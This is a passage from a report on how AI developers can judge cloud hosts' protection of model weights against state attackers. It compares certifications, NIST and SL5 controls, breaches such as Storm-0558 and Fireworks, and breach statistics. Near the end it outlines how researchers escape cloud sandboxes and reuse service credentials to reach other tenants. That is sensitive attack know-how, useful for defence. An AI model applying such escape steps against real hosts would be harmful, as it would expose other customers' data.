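| Who designed the tests and wrote the conclusions? | The assessor, after studying this host | The host or its compliance software supplied them |
| How many reports does the firm issue each year, and with how many staff? | Enough time for each client | A few days for each report |
| What other business does it have with the host or its software supplier? | None, or little | Consulting work, or a steady flow of referred clients |
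| How did it collect evidence? | It ran its own queries or watched them run on live systems | Screenshots and prepared demonstrations |
| What did it ask for and not receive? | A short, specific list | "Nothing", for a very large system |
| Has the host changed assessors recently? | A routine change that both firms confirm | The earlier firm declines to discuss it |
| Has a peer reviewer or FedRAMP found fault with the firm? | A clean recent review, or a fault since corrected | The firm won't say |

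Dividing the number of reports an audit firm issues each year by its number of auditors helps show whether it has enough staff. If ten auditors issue 500 reports a year, each handles 50 and has fewer than five working days per report. That is very little time to test whether a cloud host's controls worked over a whole year.

A low price can be another warning sign. DeepDelver says Delve cut its quote from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else were free, $6,000 would pay for only $30 an hour of testing. DeepDelver says the customer received only an automated scan.

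A buyer with two reports from the same audit firm can compare them. Similar controls are little cause for concern, but the test results should differ, since most systems produce a few exceptions over a year. If two unrelated hosts have identically worded results, the buyer should ask the firm for its sample sizes and test dates.

Assessors owe their clients confidentiality, so the buyer will need the host's permission to ask them these questions. The buyer should request a call without the host's staff present, since Coalfire and Kratos reportedly voiced their doubts only in private. A developer with enough at stake can also choose and pay its own assessor so that the host doesn't control the fee, but the host must still agree to give that assessor access.

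## Comparing certified controls with what state attackers can do

Suppose a host's certifications are genuine, cover the right services and come from careful assessors. The developer still has to judge how the certified controls would fare against the attacker it chose. The case for doubting them has three premises:

1. Assessors check whether each control in a baseline exists and works as described, not how much effort would defeat it.
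2. The people who wrote the baselines assumed ordinary threats.
3. Several routes open to state attackers lie at least partly outside the baselines. They include unknown software flaws, bribed staff, tampered hardware and physical access.

If all three are true, passing a baseline is weak evidence that a host could stop a top espionage service. A certified host might still be able to, because it may have strong protections that no baseline requires, such as the AWS design that keeps the company's own operators out of customers' machines. The buyer would need other evidence to judge this.

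NIST's baselines are the best place to test the premises because FedRAMP builds on them and they are more specific than the criteria for SOC 2 or ISO 27001.

### How much effort defeats a control

Most assessments judge controls one at a time. According to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, assessors have traditionally recorded a pass or a fail for each control. NIST suggests grouping controls that serve one purpose, such as secure remote login, and judging whether the group achieves it. That is an improvement, but a login system can work as its owner intended and still be breached by an attacker with a zero-day exploit.

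NIST does address the strength of controls in its purchasing control, SA-4, which is in all three baselines. SA-4 requires organisations to put "strength of mechanism requirements" into their contracts, including resistance to direct attack, but each organisation decides how strong the mechanisms must be.

Some baselines also require testers to attack the system. NIST's High baseline includes a penetration test by an independent team. FedRAMP also requires a red-team exercise every year at both Moderate and High, as Schellman notes, although none of NIST's own baselines includes one. Such an exercise can show how much effort a break-in takes, so the first premise is less true of FedRAMP High than of the other certifications. The testers are still far weaker than a state. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report that defined the security levels, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that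 US intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, using techniques that commercial penetration testers can't replicate.

### Threats that NIST leaves to the buyer

NIST lists insider threats and advanced persistent threats (APTs), its term for highly skilled attackers with large resources, among the conditions "not addressed in the baselines". It says an organisation facing either threat will probably need additional controls. This applies to all three baselines, including High, and a developer with a leading model has to assume that it faces both threats.

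The baselines contain some measures against these attackers. All three require training about insider threats. Moderate and High also require the host to divide sensitive duties among several people and to disable the accounts of staff who pose a high risk. FedRAMP also scored controls against the techniques of real attackers, some of whom work for states. The second premise is therefore too strong as it stands, although the baselines' own publisher doesn't consider their protection against spies and insiders enough.

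NIST calls the baselines a starting point and expects organisations to tailor them, which includes adding controls against specific threats. A government agency can do this for its own system, but a cloud host has many customers and little reason to design its whole service around the one whose data a foreign state most wants. So the developer will usually have to propose the extra controls itself, and may have to pay for them.

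### What the High baseline leaves out

NIST's catalogue contains many controls that none of its three baselines requires. The table gives examples for the four routes in the third premise.

| Route | Examples in the High baseline | Examples in no NIST baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown software flaws | Scanning for known flaws; a public channel for reporting flaws; isolating parts of the system | Searching for intruders who have escaped detection; using varied technologies, so that one flaw doesn't open everything |
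| Bribed or planted staff | Screening before access; monitoring of privileged users | Approval of sensitive commands by two people |
| Tampered hardware | Screening of outside developers; checking signatures on software before installation | Verifying the integrity of hardware; verifying each machine's start-up process |
| Physical access | Entry controls; alarms and surveillance | Continuous guards; double-door entrances that admit one person at a time; attempts by testers to get into the building |

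The third premise holds as long as it includes the word "partly". Every route is covered to some extent, but the measures in the middle column can be weak. For example, a host can satisfy the screening control by checking criminal records, which is unlikely to expose an agent a state has prepared for the job.

The buyer can ask the host about each control in the right-hand column, since the host may have adopted it voluntarily. FedRAMP also adds controls to NIST's baselines, so before asking, the buyer can check FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, a page of its public control list that marks which classes require each control.

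### What a baseline is still good for

State attackers who can get in with a stolen password or through an unpatched server have no reason to risk a valuable zero-day or an agent. All three baselines require a second proof of identity at login. The High baseline also requires the host to keep its logs on a separate system and protect them cryptographically, which makes it harder for an intruder to erase the evidence. These measures stop many ordinary criminals and force a state to use more expensive methods.

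NIST expects an organisation to account for every control in its baseline and record why it left any out. This paperwork also has some value to a buyer who obtains it, because they can challenge particular decisions, which is much harder if the host has written nothing down.

The same certification can be good evidence that a host could stop one attacker but poor evidence that it could stop another. In an invented example, 50 of 100 hosts could stop an OC2 attacker, and only five of those could also stop an OC4 operation. Of the 60 certified hosts, 45 could stop the OC2 attacker, including all five that could stop the OC4 operation, and 15 could stop neither.

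| | All 100 hosts | The 60 certified hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Could stop OC2 | 50% | 75% |
| Could stop OC4 | 5% | 8% |

The certification is quite informative for a buyer worried about OC2, but a buyer worried about OC4 can use it to rule out 40 hosts and still find that 55 of the remaining 60 are unsuitable. The real figures are unknown, but the pattern will be similar wherever most hosts that a state could breach can still pass the assessment.

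### Requirements written for state attackers

NIST has also published requirements aimed at APTs, in SP 800-172. It wrote the first edition, in 2021, to protect sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems when that information belongs to a critical programme or a high-value asset. The law firm Wiley, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, describes these attackers as generally linked to states such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and able to combine hacking with physical and deceptive methods.

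According to Konfirmity's *NIST SP 800-172*, the 2021 edition of the NIST standard had 35 requirements, including one that two people approve sensitive actions. In May 2026 NIST replaced it with a revision that expands the requirements on access, network separation, asset management and supply chains. It published matching assessment procedures at the same time.

SP 800-172 is much closer to what a developer needs than an ordinary baseline, but a host's claim to "meet SP 800-172" may cover few requirements or systems. The requirements take effect through contracts with federal agencies, and each agency chooses which ones to apply. Pillitteri and Ross (2026), in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, write that they don't expect agencies to select them all. A private developer should ask which requirements the host has implemented, and on which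 systems. It can also copy the relevant ones into its own contract and use NIST's procedures to check that the host meets them.

### Five controls in the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further and addresses OC5, the top operations of the most capable states. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The March 2026 text, version 0.1, is a preliminary draft. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because the task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

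The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53. It repeats NIST's wording for each control and adds stricter values and guidance, so a buyer can see where the two differ.

Its design puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, isolated areas called Weight Enclaves hold the most capable models and the machines that train and run them. All the hardware is in rooms called Red Zones, whose construction is based on the rules for US intelligence facilities.

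| Control | In NIST's High baseline? | What the SL5 Standard adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | No | Two people approve operations on the weights or their keys. For weight operations, at least one has passed the strictest vetting. |
| Approved software only, CM-7(5) | Yes | An enclave runs only tested, signed code, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. |
| Emissions shielding, PE-19(1) | No | Shielded rooms and filtered power, plus shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. |
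| Restricted physical access, PE-2(3) | No | Two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the strictest vetting needs an escort. |
| Preventing theft of data, SC-7(10) | No, but FedRAMP High includes it | Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. |

The second row shows how much two versions of one control can differ. A host satisfies NIST's version by listing the programs it allows, blocking all others and reviewing the list as often as it chooses. That list could include thousands of programs, some of them debugging tools that can read a machine's memory, whereas the list for an enclave would contain only what the model needs.

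The two-person rules are meant to counter bribery, but they don't eliminate it. RAND put an OC4 operation's chance of success with bribes between 60% and 80%. If an attacker had a 70% chance with each of two employees, and the attempts were independent, it would recruit both 49% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because RAND's figure covers bribing anyone useful at the target, while this attacker needs two particular people who work together, either of whom might report the approach. Even so, a host needs more than two-person approval to stop an OC4 operation.

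For emissions, the standard gives a number that a laboratory can measure. The shielded racks have to weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Since a radio signal's power falls with the square of distance, a listener would have to be about 100,000 times closer to receive the same signal. Equipment that could pick up an unshielded machine from 100 metres away would, in principle, have to be within a millimetre. (The formula is unreliable so near the source, but it gives an idea of the scale.)

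### Capping the speed of theft

ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* lists the fifth control as part of FedRAMP's High baseline. The control, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)*, requires a host to prevent data theft and test its defences at a set frequency, but it doesn't mention bandwidth. A host might satisfy it with software that looks for suspicious content in outgoing files, which a thief could defeat by encrypting the weights first.

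A hardware limit on the speed of outgoing data slows theft even if nobody notices it. At 250 kilobits per second, sending out two terabytes would take about two years. The SL5 Standard tells organisations to set their own limit according to the size of the model and the attacker they expect.

The method works only if the weights are much larger than everything that has to leave the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A research enclave might send out a few summaries a day. A data centre that sends the public a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second. A thief who could use that whole connection could copy two terabytes in under six days. The standard suggests reducing the output, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers. That may not be enough for a busy public service, so a developer should ask the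 host for each facility's output limit and work out how long its own model would take to copy.

The limit would also complicate training. Each enclave has to fit inside one building, and larger transfers between enclaves have to go on encrypted disks. A developer that trains one model across several sites would have to work differently.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or that even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from a state. They also say that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious material that a skilled attacker has hidden in training data. They leave open how much shielding the racks need and whether suitable AI chips will arrive in time.

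The last of these affects what a host can offer today. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Confidential computing may therefore stop a curious administrator but not a technician with laboratory equipment and time alone with the machine.

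The SL5 Standard is also a list of controls, and an organisation could implement all of them and still be breached. It lets the organisation's own security chief accredit the facility, and lists as an open question whether that gives any real assurance. A host that announced "SL5 compliance" on this basis would be using a much better list than FedRAMP's, but would provide less independent evidence that it follows the list.

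An ordinary cloud region could hardly comply with the draft, because customers reach its management plane over the internet. A developer can still ask for individual measures from the draft that don't require the host to rebuild its whole cloud, such as two-person access to a server hall and a cap on outgoing traffic.

### Gaps that come from the hardware

Some baseline controls fit AI data centres badly whoever the attacker is. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains leading models. The standards include SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. FAI found that none of their writers had this kind of facility in mind, and identified six gaps:

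- **Traffic.** Many standard defences inspect data entering and leaving a network. In a training cluster, most data moves between chips inside it, where there is often nowhere to put an inspection device.
- **Management plane.** Each server has a small controller that can operate it remotely. An intruder who takes over the systems that run these controllers may be able to spread across the whole cluster.
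- **Hardware and suppliers.** The cluster depends on built-in software in its chips, network cards and switches. Few companies make them, so buyers have little power to demand changes.
- **Checkpoints.** Existing standards don't cover their integrity, or access to them, well enough.
- **Detection and response.** Ordinary monitoring may be too slow for the volume of data, and stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
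- **Physical security and emissions.** Outside classified facilities, standards rarely call for enough protection against eavesdropping on a machine's signals.

FAI considered only data centres with one owner and one tenant, where cross-tenant flaws aren't a danger. A shared cloud has that problem in addition to these six. The report compares documents, so it can't show how often attackers exploit the gaps or how well any particular host has closed them.

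FAI says existing standards work for the environments they were written for, and recommends starting from NIST's High baseline and adding an overlay for AI. Thiergart and colleagues took the same approach a month later, and plan to link their standard to the Defense Department's IL6, which incorporates FedRAMP High. The best defence of the baselines is probably that even people who find them inadequate against states would rather extend them than start again.

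### How far NIST's AI overlays have got

NIST is developing its own AI overlays, but a host can't yet show that it meets one. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST renamed it in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, four for organisations that use various kinds of AI and one for developers. As of the page's last update on 20 October, NIST had released only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI.

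The developer overlay is the most relevant to model weights, which NIST mentions among the components it wants to protect. But none of the five overlays is specifically for companies that host other people's models. A host that says it follows "the AI overlay" could mean a NIST outline or the SL5 draft. The two are very different, so the buyer should ask for the title and version.

### A facility designed around the attacker

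RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres starts with what an attacker might use and removes it. Engineers include only the features that the facility needs and build them for that purpose. For the most important components, they use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified. A proof can rule out whole classes of unknown flaws, whereas a scanner finds only flaws that somebody has already described. But a proof covers only the properties that the engineers specified, and it can't prevent attacks such as bribing a guard.

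RAND says that organisations could build such a facility now with proven technology. The facility would sacrifice much of the usefulness of leading AI systems, since it doesn't train models, keeps its software fixed and admits few people. RAND's claim is therefore compatible with Nevo's view that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of these systems and defend them against the most capable states. RAND recommends the facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says the next steps are detailed design and prototypes. It can't yet replace a commercial cloud for a developer that sells access to millions of people and updates its models every few weeks.

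### Comparing one route at a time

A developer can apply all this to an ordinary host by asking, for each attack route the host has to defend against, which controls block it, whether any go beyond the baseline, what an attacker would need to defeat them, and who has tried to.

Take a corrupt technician in the data centre. A weak answer from the host would be:

> Our FedRAMP High controls include personnel screening, badge access and video surveillance.

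All of that could be true, and the technician would have passed the screening, would own a badge and would have a reason to be on camera. A more useful answer would be:

> No one can enter the hall alone. The disks hold only encrypted weights, and a technician's account can't request the keys. We destroy failed disks on site with a witness present. Last year, testers with a technician's badge and login spent 40 days trying to copy a dummy model and failed.

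The second answer shows what the attacker would have to do next: recruit a second person, get access to the keys through someone else, or attack the memory of a running machine. The developer can then compare each of these with the abilities of the attacker it chose. For OC4, 40 days of testing is short, and the answer doesn't mention physical attacks on memory, so the developer should ask about those. It should also put the answer into the contract, where it can use SA-4's phrase "strength of mechanism", which a host with FedRAMP High will already know.

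## Breaches at certified clouds and studies of breach rates

The best-documented case of a state attacker defeating a certified cloud is the theft of US officials' email from Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft calls the attackers Storm-0558, and several investigators have tied them to the Chinese government. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a former US government panel of officials and private security experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, to reconstruct the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

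### How an old key opened government mailboxes

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the host's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. A service such as email checks the signature and lets the holder in. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge tokens for any user the key covers, without knowing any passwords.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft planned to retire it in March 2021 but ran into delays. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old, although its system for business and government accounts already replaced keys automatically.

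A consumer key should have worked only for consumer mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a shared service that listed the valid keys for both consumer and business accounts, but it hadn't properly updated the code that programs used to tell the two kinds of account apart. Its business email service therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. This flaw let Storm-0558 use the stolen key to access essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

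At the end of the Board's review, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key, though it had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider. It did know of an earlier intrusion. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks and gave an Affirmed engineer access to its corporate network. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. In 2021 the group used the engineer's access to enter the network, where it searched for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspects that the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence.

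### A customer noticed first

The group was reading email by 15 May 2023 and kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It reached 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed odd activity on 15 June. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to individual mailboxes, and its security team had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, for unusual patterns in that log. The alert had given false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal. The team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

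Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised devices. On 26 June it discovered that they were using tokens signed with its own key. Almost immediately after Microsoft disabled the key, Storm-0558 tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, which suggests that it had lost its original means of access.

Other victims couldn't investigate properly. The Commerce Department hadn't bought the premium licence, so Microsoft had no detailed log of past access to give it. British victims had the same problem. A developer that stores its weights with a host could also be unable to investigate a breach properly if it can't see who has read its storage or used its decryption keys. The Board recommended that hosts log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, keep the logs for at least six months and provide them free. A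 developer can ask for this in its contract, but it also needs someone to read the logs.

### What the Board found

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It based this partly on what other large hosts were already doing. Google recorded as many of its tokens as possible in a database so it could recognise tokens it had never issued. AWS signed each request so a thief who captured it could only repeat the same action. Oracle gave each customer its own keys.

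The Board listed eight practices of this kind, each already in use at one or more major hosts. It said that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the attack. A developer can turn several of them into questions:

- How old is the oldest signing key still in use, and does software replace keys automatically?
- Can one key sign tokens for more than one tenant?
- Would the host notice a validly signed token that it had never issued?
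- Where does the host store its signing keys, and who can copy them?

The Board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote in a post that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a system saves when it fails. It soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the meantime, customers could reasonably have thought Microsoft had found the cause and fixed it.

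The Board found that the US government's compliance rules, including FedRAMP's, did not consistently require sound management of keys or issuing of tokens. It recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old approvals, giving priority to widely used and high-value services, and that experts carry out special reviews in especially serious cases. It also recommended that FedRAMP set up a technical advisory group and strengthen its logging requirements, and that NIST update its control catalogue to account for the risks to cloud identity systems. It asked CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to check every year which of the eight practices the major hosts followed, and to publish the results and the names of any hosts that refused to answer.

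The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. Much of what the public knows about later breaches comes from the companies involved, which have an interest in how serious the breaches appear.

### Other state intrusions

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a second state group had got into its corporate email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US government attributes it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. By Microsoft's account, the intruders guessed the password of an old test account that had no multifactor authentication. Guessing passwords is within the means of an OC1 attacker. In March Microsoft added that the intruders had reached some of its source code and internal systems.

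The Board didn't investigate the Russian intrusion but was troubled that it came only months after the Chinese one. Joyce, who served on the Board, credits Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) with significant efforts since then to repair old systems and strengthen its basic security.

In 2025 a state group broke into the Microsoft Azure environment where Commvault, a backup company, ran its service. CISA warned that the intruders might have taken credentials that gave access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Commvault said they had not reached the backups it stored. A developer's cloud host may also depend on suppliers that hold credentials for its systems.

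State attackers also want cloud computing power. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) describes a September 2026 report from Google that China-linked hackers were running AI inside cloud environments they had broken into. This let them use their victims' computing power and made outsiders less likely to monitor them. It suggests that a thief without AI chips might run a stolen model in a breached cloud, though this case wasn't a theft of weights.

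### Unfinished weights at Fireworks

In October 2026 criminals reached customers' unfinished model weights at Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials. On 23 October attackers breached an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they went through that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program.

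Fireworks disclosed a wider breach over the following month. In its first notice, on 9 October, it reported access to internal secrets but no sign that account or model data had leaked (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). On 9 November it expanded the list of affected data to include billing information and, for a few customers, secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished weights. It said it had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the prompts and answers passing through its inference service.

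*Fireworks AI incident* (2026), by the workspace company Notion, gives a customer's timeline that shows the same pattern. Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November about a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks a day later. On 8 November, 15 days after the second intrusion, Fireworks confirmed the full dataset, which included transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI. If someone had stolen a developer's weights, deleting them from the host at that point would not have helped.

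The attackers also used Fireworks to reach data that customers kept elsewhere. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, where an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that state filings showed nearly 7,900 affected people by mid-November. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage folder. The folder contained further credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

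Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that steals and resells access to AI models, a practice known as LLMjacking. *Uber Says Its Drivers' Licenses Were Stolen From an AI Vendor* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that this attribution is Fireworks' own and that Bot Mutiny couldn't check it. If Fireworks is right, the group probably wasn't after the weights. An OC4 operation seeking the weights would have had more people and time to find them.

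### Other AI hosts in 2026

Stolen access to models is worth a lot of money. Google's investigators, quoted by Greig, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some victims lost a total of $1 million before they cut the thieves off. Nanos and colleagues argue that Anthropic's measures against distillation have helped turn neoclouds and inference companies into targets.

Northflank, a cloud platform for running applications, responded within minutes to a breach on 30 October but still had to tell customers to replace every secret they had stored there. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that an alert came at 11:43, an engineer looked at it a minute later, and a first fix to the network rules followed at 12:02. The company told customers to assume that the attackers had decrypted all their stored secrets. Some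 customers had already seen strangers using their AI accounts. Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026) reports that two other software companies, WorkOS and Trigger.dev, disclosed breaches at about the same time.

Attackers broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, through code that processes datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and improved its alerts so that serious ones would reach someone within minutes on any day.

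There is much less evidence on two other cases. Nanos and colleagues list breaches at Lightning AI, which rents out AI computing, and at Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud programme, but give no details. Cloud One runs applications at several of the Defense Department's impact levels, so the breach would be weak evidence about security at IL5 or IL6 unless the intruders reached applications at those levels. A buyer should ask each organisation for its own account before treating either case as evidence.

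Some thefts came to light only because outsiders planted traceable data. Between July and November, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique web address and fake credentials that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties opened the addresses and tried the credentials. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' prompts on to many hosts, then dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from the list it recommended to customers who wanted no data kept, according to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026). A developer could use the same method by storing fake credentials beside its model weights. An alert would show that someone had accessed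 the folder, although a careful spy might copy the weights without using the credentials.

### What the certifications covered

Several of the breached companies held certifications, but these didn't necessarily cover the part that the attackers reached.

| Host | Relevant certifications | What the attackers reached | Was it in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | FedRAMP, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for its cloud email | Customers' mailboxes, using a consumer signing key | The email service was. The Board doesn't say whether assessors examined the consumer key system |
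| Microsoft, 2023–24 | The same | The company's own email, source code and internal systems | Probably not, for the most part, because the certifications cover services sold to customers |
| Commvault, 2025 | FedRAMP High for its government cloud | Its commercial service | Not under FedRAMP, because the government cloud is separate |
| Fireworks, 2026 | SOC 2 Type II, announced in 2024 | Development machines at an outside provider, and some customers' data and weights | Depends on whether the report includes those machines and that provider |
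| Hugging Face, 2026 | SOC 2 Type II | Internal clusters | Depends on the report's system description |

When a certification's scope is narrow, the assessor can't be blamed for a system that nobody asked them to examine, but that doesn't help the customer. The attackers started from a consumer key in one Microsoft case and a forgotten test account in the other, and a buyer of cloud email would have had little reason to ask about either. A developer can ask the host which systems outside the certified scope hold keys or accounts that work inside it.

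### Do certified organisations have fewer breaches?

To find out whether certification helps, researchers have to compare breach rates at certified and uncertified companies. A list of breaches at certified companies isn't enough, because uncertified companies have breaches too.

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies five basic kinds of protection, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The protections probably stop many common attacks, but careful organisations are also more likely to apply for a certificate, and that alone can produce a large difference in claims.

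Suppose that 1,000 careful companies each have a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, and 1,000 careless ones a 10% chance. If 800 of the careful companies and 200 of the careless ones get a certificate that has no effect at all, the expected numbers are:

| | Careful | Careless | Expected breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 800 | 200 | 16 + 20 = 36 | 3.6% |
| Uncertified | 200 | 800 | 4 + 80 = 84 | 8.4% |

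The certified companies have 57% fewer breaches even though the certificate did nothing.

Certification can also attract less trustworthy companies. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites certified by TRUSTe, a privacy-seal company, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The seal was easy to get, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from it. TRUSTe's seal was a much weaker check than a FedRAMP assessment, but a new neocloud choosing a SOC 2 auditor may have a similar incentive to pick a lenient one.

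*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), a better-designed study, matched US hospitals that formally declared that they met a federal standard for electronic records, which included security requirements, with similar hospitals that had made no declaration. It then compared how breaches changed in each group. Hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose in the short term and fell later. The declaration made no detectable difference to breaches by malicious insiders, who are among the people a developer most needs a host to stop. Matching removes much of the selection effect, but it can't account for differences between hospitals that the researchers couldn't measure.

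HITRUST, which runs a security certification popular in US health care, reports that 0.59% of its certified environments had a breach in 2024. It is hard to judge the effect of certification from this figure without the rate for comparable uncertified environments. Research on ISO 27001 is even less useful here, because much of it measures companies' finances rather than their breaches.

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers about individual security controls with their later claims. Organisations that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were almost six times less likely to have an incident. The same selection problem applies, since organisations that do this are probably careful in other ways. Still, the result gives a buyer a reason to ask how a host configures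 its machines as well as which certificates it holds.

### Why the figures miss state attackers

Almost all of these figures describe ordinary crime and accidents. Criminals reveal a breach when they demand a ransom, and victims have to report one to claim insurance, but a spy who copies a file may cause no visible loss. Without the Big Yellow Taxi alert, the Storm-0558 intrusion might have gone uncounted for much longer.

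Successful state attacks on hosts are also too rare to compare statistically. Suppose that such attackers succeed against 2% of uncertified hosts each year (p₁) and 1% of certified ones (p₂), so that certification halves the risk. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need roughly this many host-years in each group, where one host observed for one year counts as one host-year:

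> n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 2,300

With 25 hosts in each group, that would take about 92 years. If only one successful attack in five became known, the observed rates would fall to 0.4% and 0.2%, and the study would need about 11,700 host-years per group, which would take nearly 470 years with groups of the same size. The real share may be lower than one in five, given what national security experts told RAND about unreported attacks.

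Better security can even make a host look worse. Suppose that state attackers break into 1% of certified hosts and 2% of uncertified ones. If certified hosts keep better logs and discover half of these intrusions, while uncertified hosts discover only a fifth, the recorded rates would be 0.5% for certified hosts and 0.4% for uncertified ones.

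## How researchers have crossed between customers on the large clouds

Breach records miss most of what state attackers do, so a buyer also needs to know what flaws a host's systems have had. The main public source of this information is outside researchers, who rent ordinary accounts and look for ways to reach other customers' data. They report what they find to the host, which normally fixes the flaw before anyone publishes it. Since 2021, researchers have described cross-tenant flaws at Microsoft, Amazon and Google, several of which would have exposed every customer's data in the affected service.

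### The usual route

Most of the attacks go through four steps:

1. The researcher gets a shared service to run the researcher's own code. Some services allow this, while others do it only because of a bug.
2. The code escapes from its sandbox, the restricted environment that is supposed to confine it.
3. Outside the sandbox, the researcher finds a credential, such as a key or token, that the service uses for its own work.
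4. The credential turns out to work for other customers too.

The fourth step does the most damage because the credential also opens other customers' data. Without that access, the escape would be a minor problem. The credential is so broad because a database service has to reach every customer's database, and one powerful key is simpler to manage than thousands of narrow ones.

The security company Wiz has used this pattern to choose its targets. After its first major find, it looked for a popular service that held sensitive data and gave each customer a virtual machine inside the host's internal network. It preferred services where customers weren't supposed to run code, because their developers had probably taken fewer precautions.

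### CosmosEscape

On 30 July 2026 Wiz disclosed a flaw in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's flagship database service, that gave access to every database on it. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains how its researchers gained that access, with some help from an early version of Wiz's AI system for finding flaws.

Cosmos DB accepts queries in several languages, including Gremlin, which is for data about connections, such as who knows whom. An odd error message suggested to the researchers that Microsoft had built its own Gremlin engine. This engine turned each query into program code and ran it, with restrictions meant to allow only ordinary Gremlin operations. The restrictions didn't properly account for reflection, a feature that lets a running program inspect and call other code. By sending queries to their own database, the researchers could read and write files on Microsoft's machine and eventually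 run any command there.

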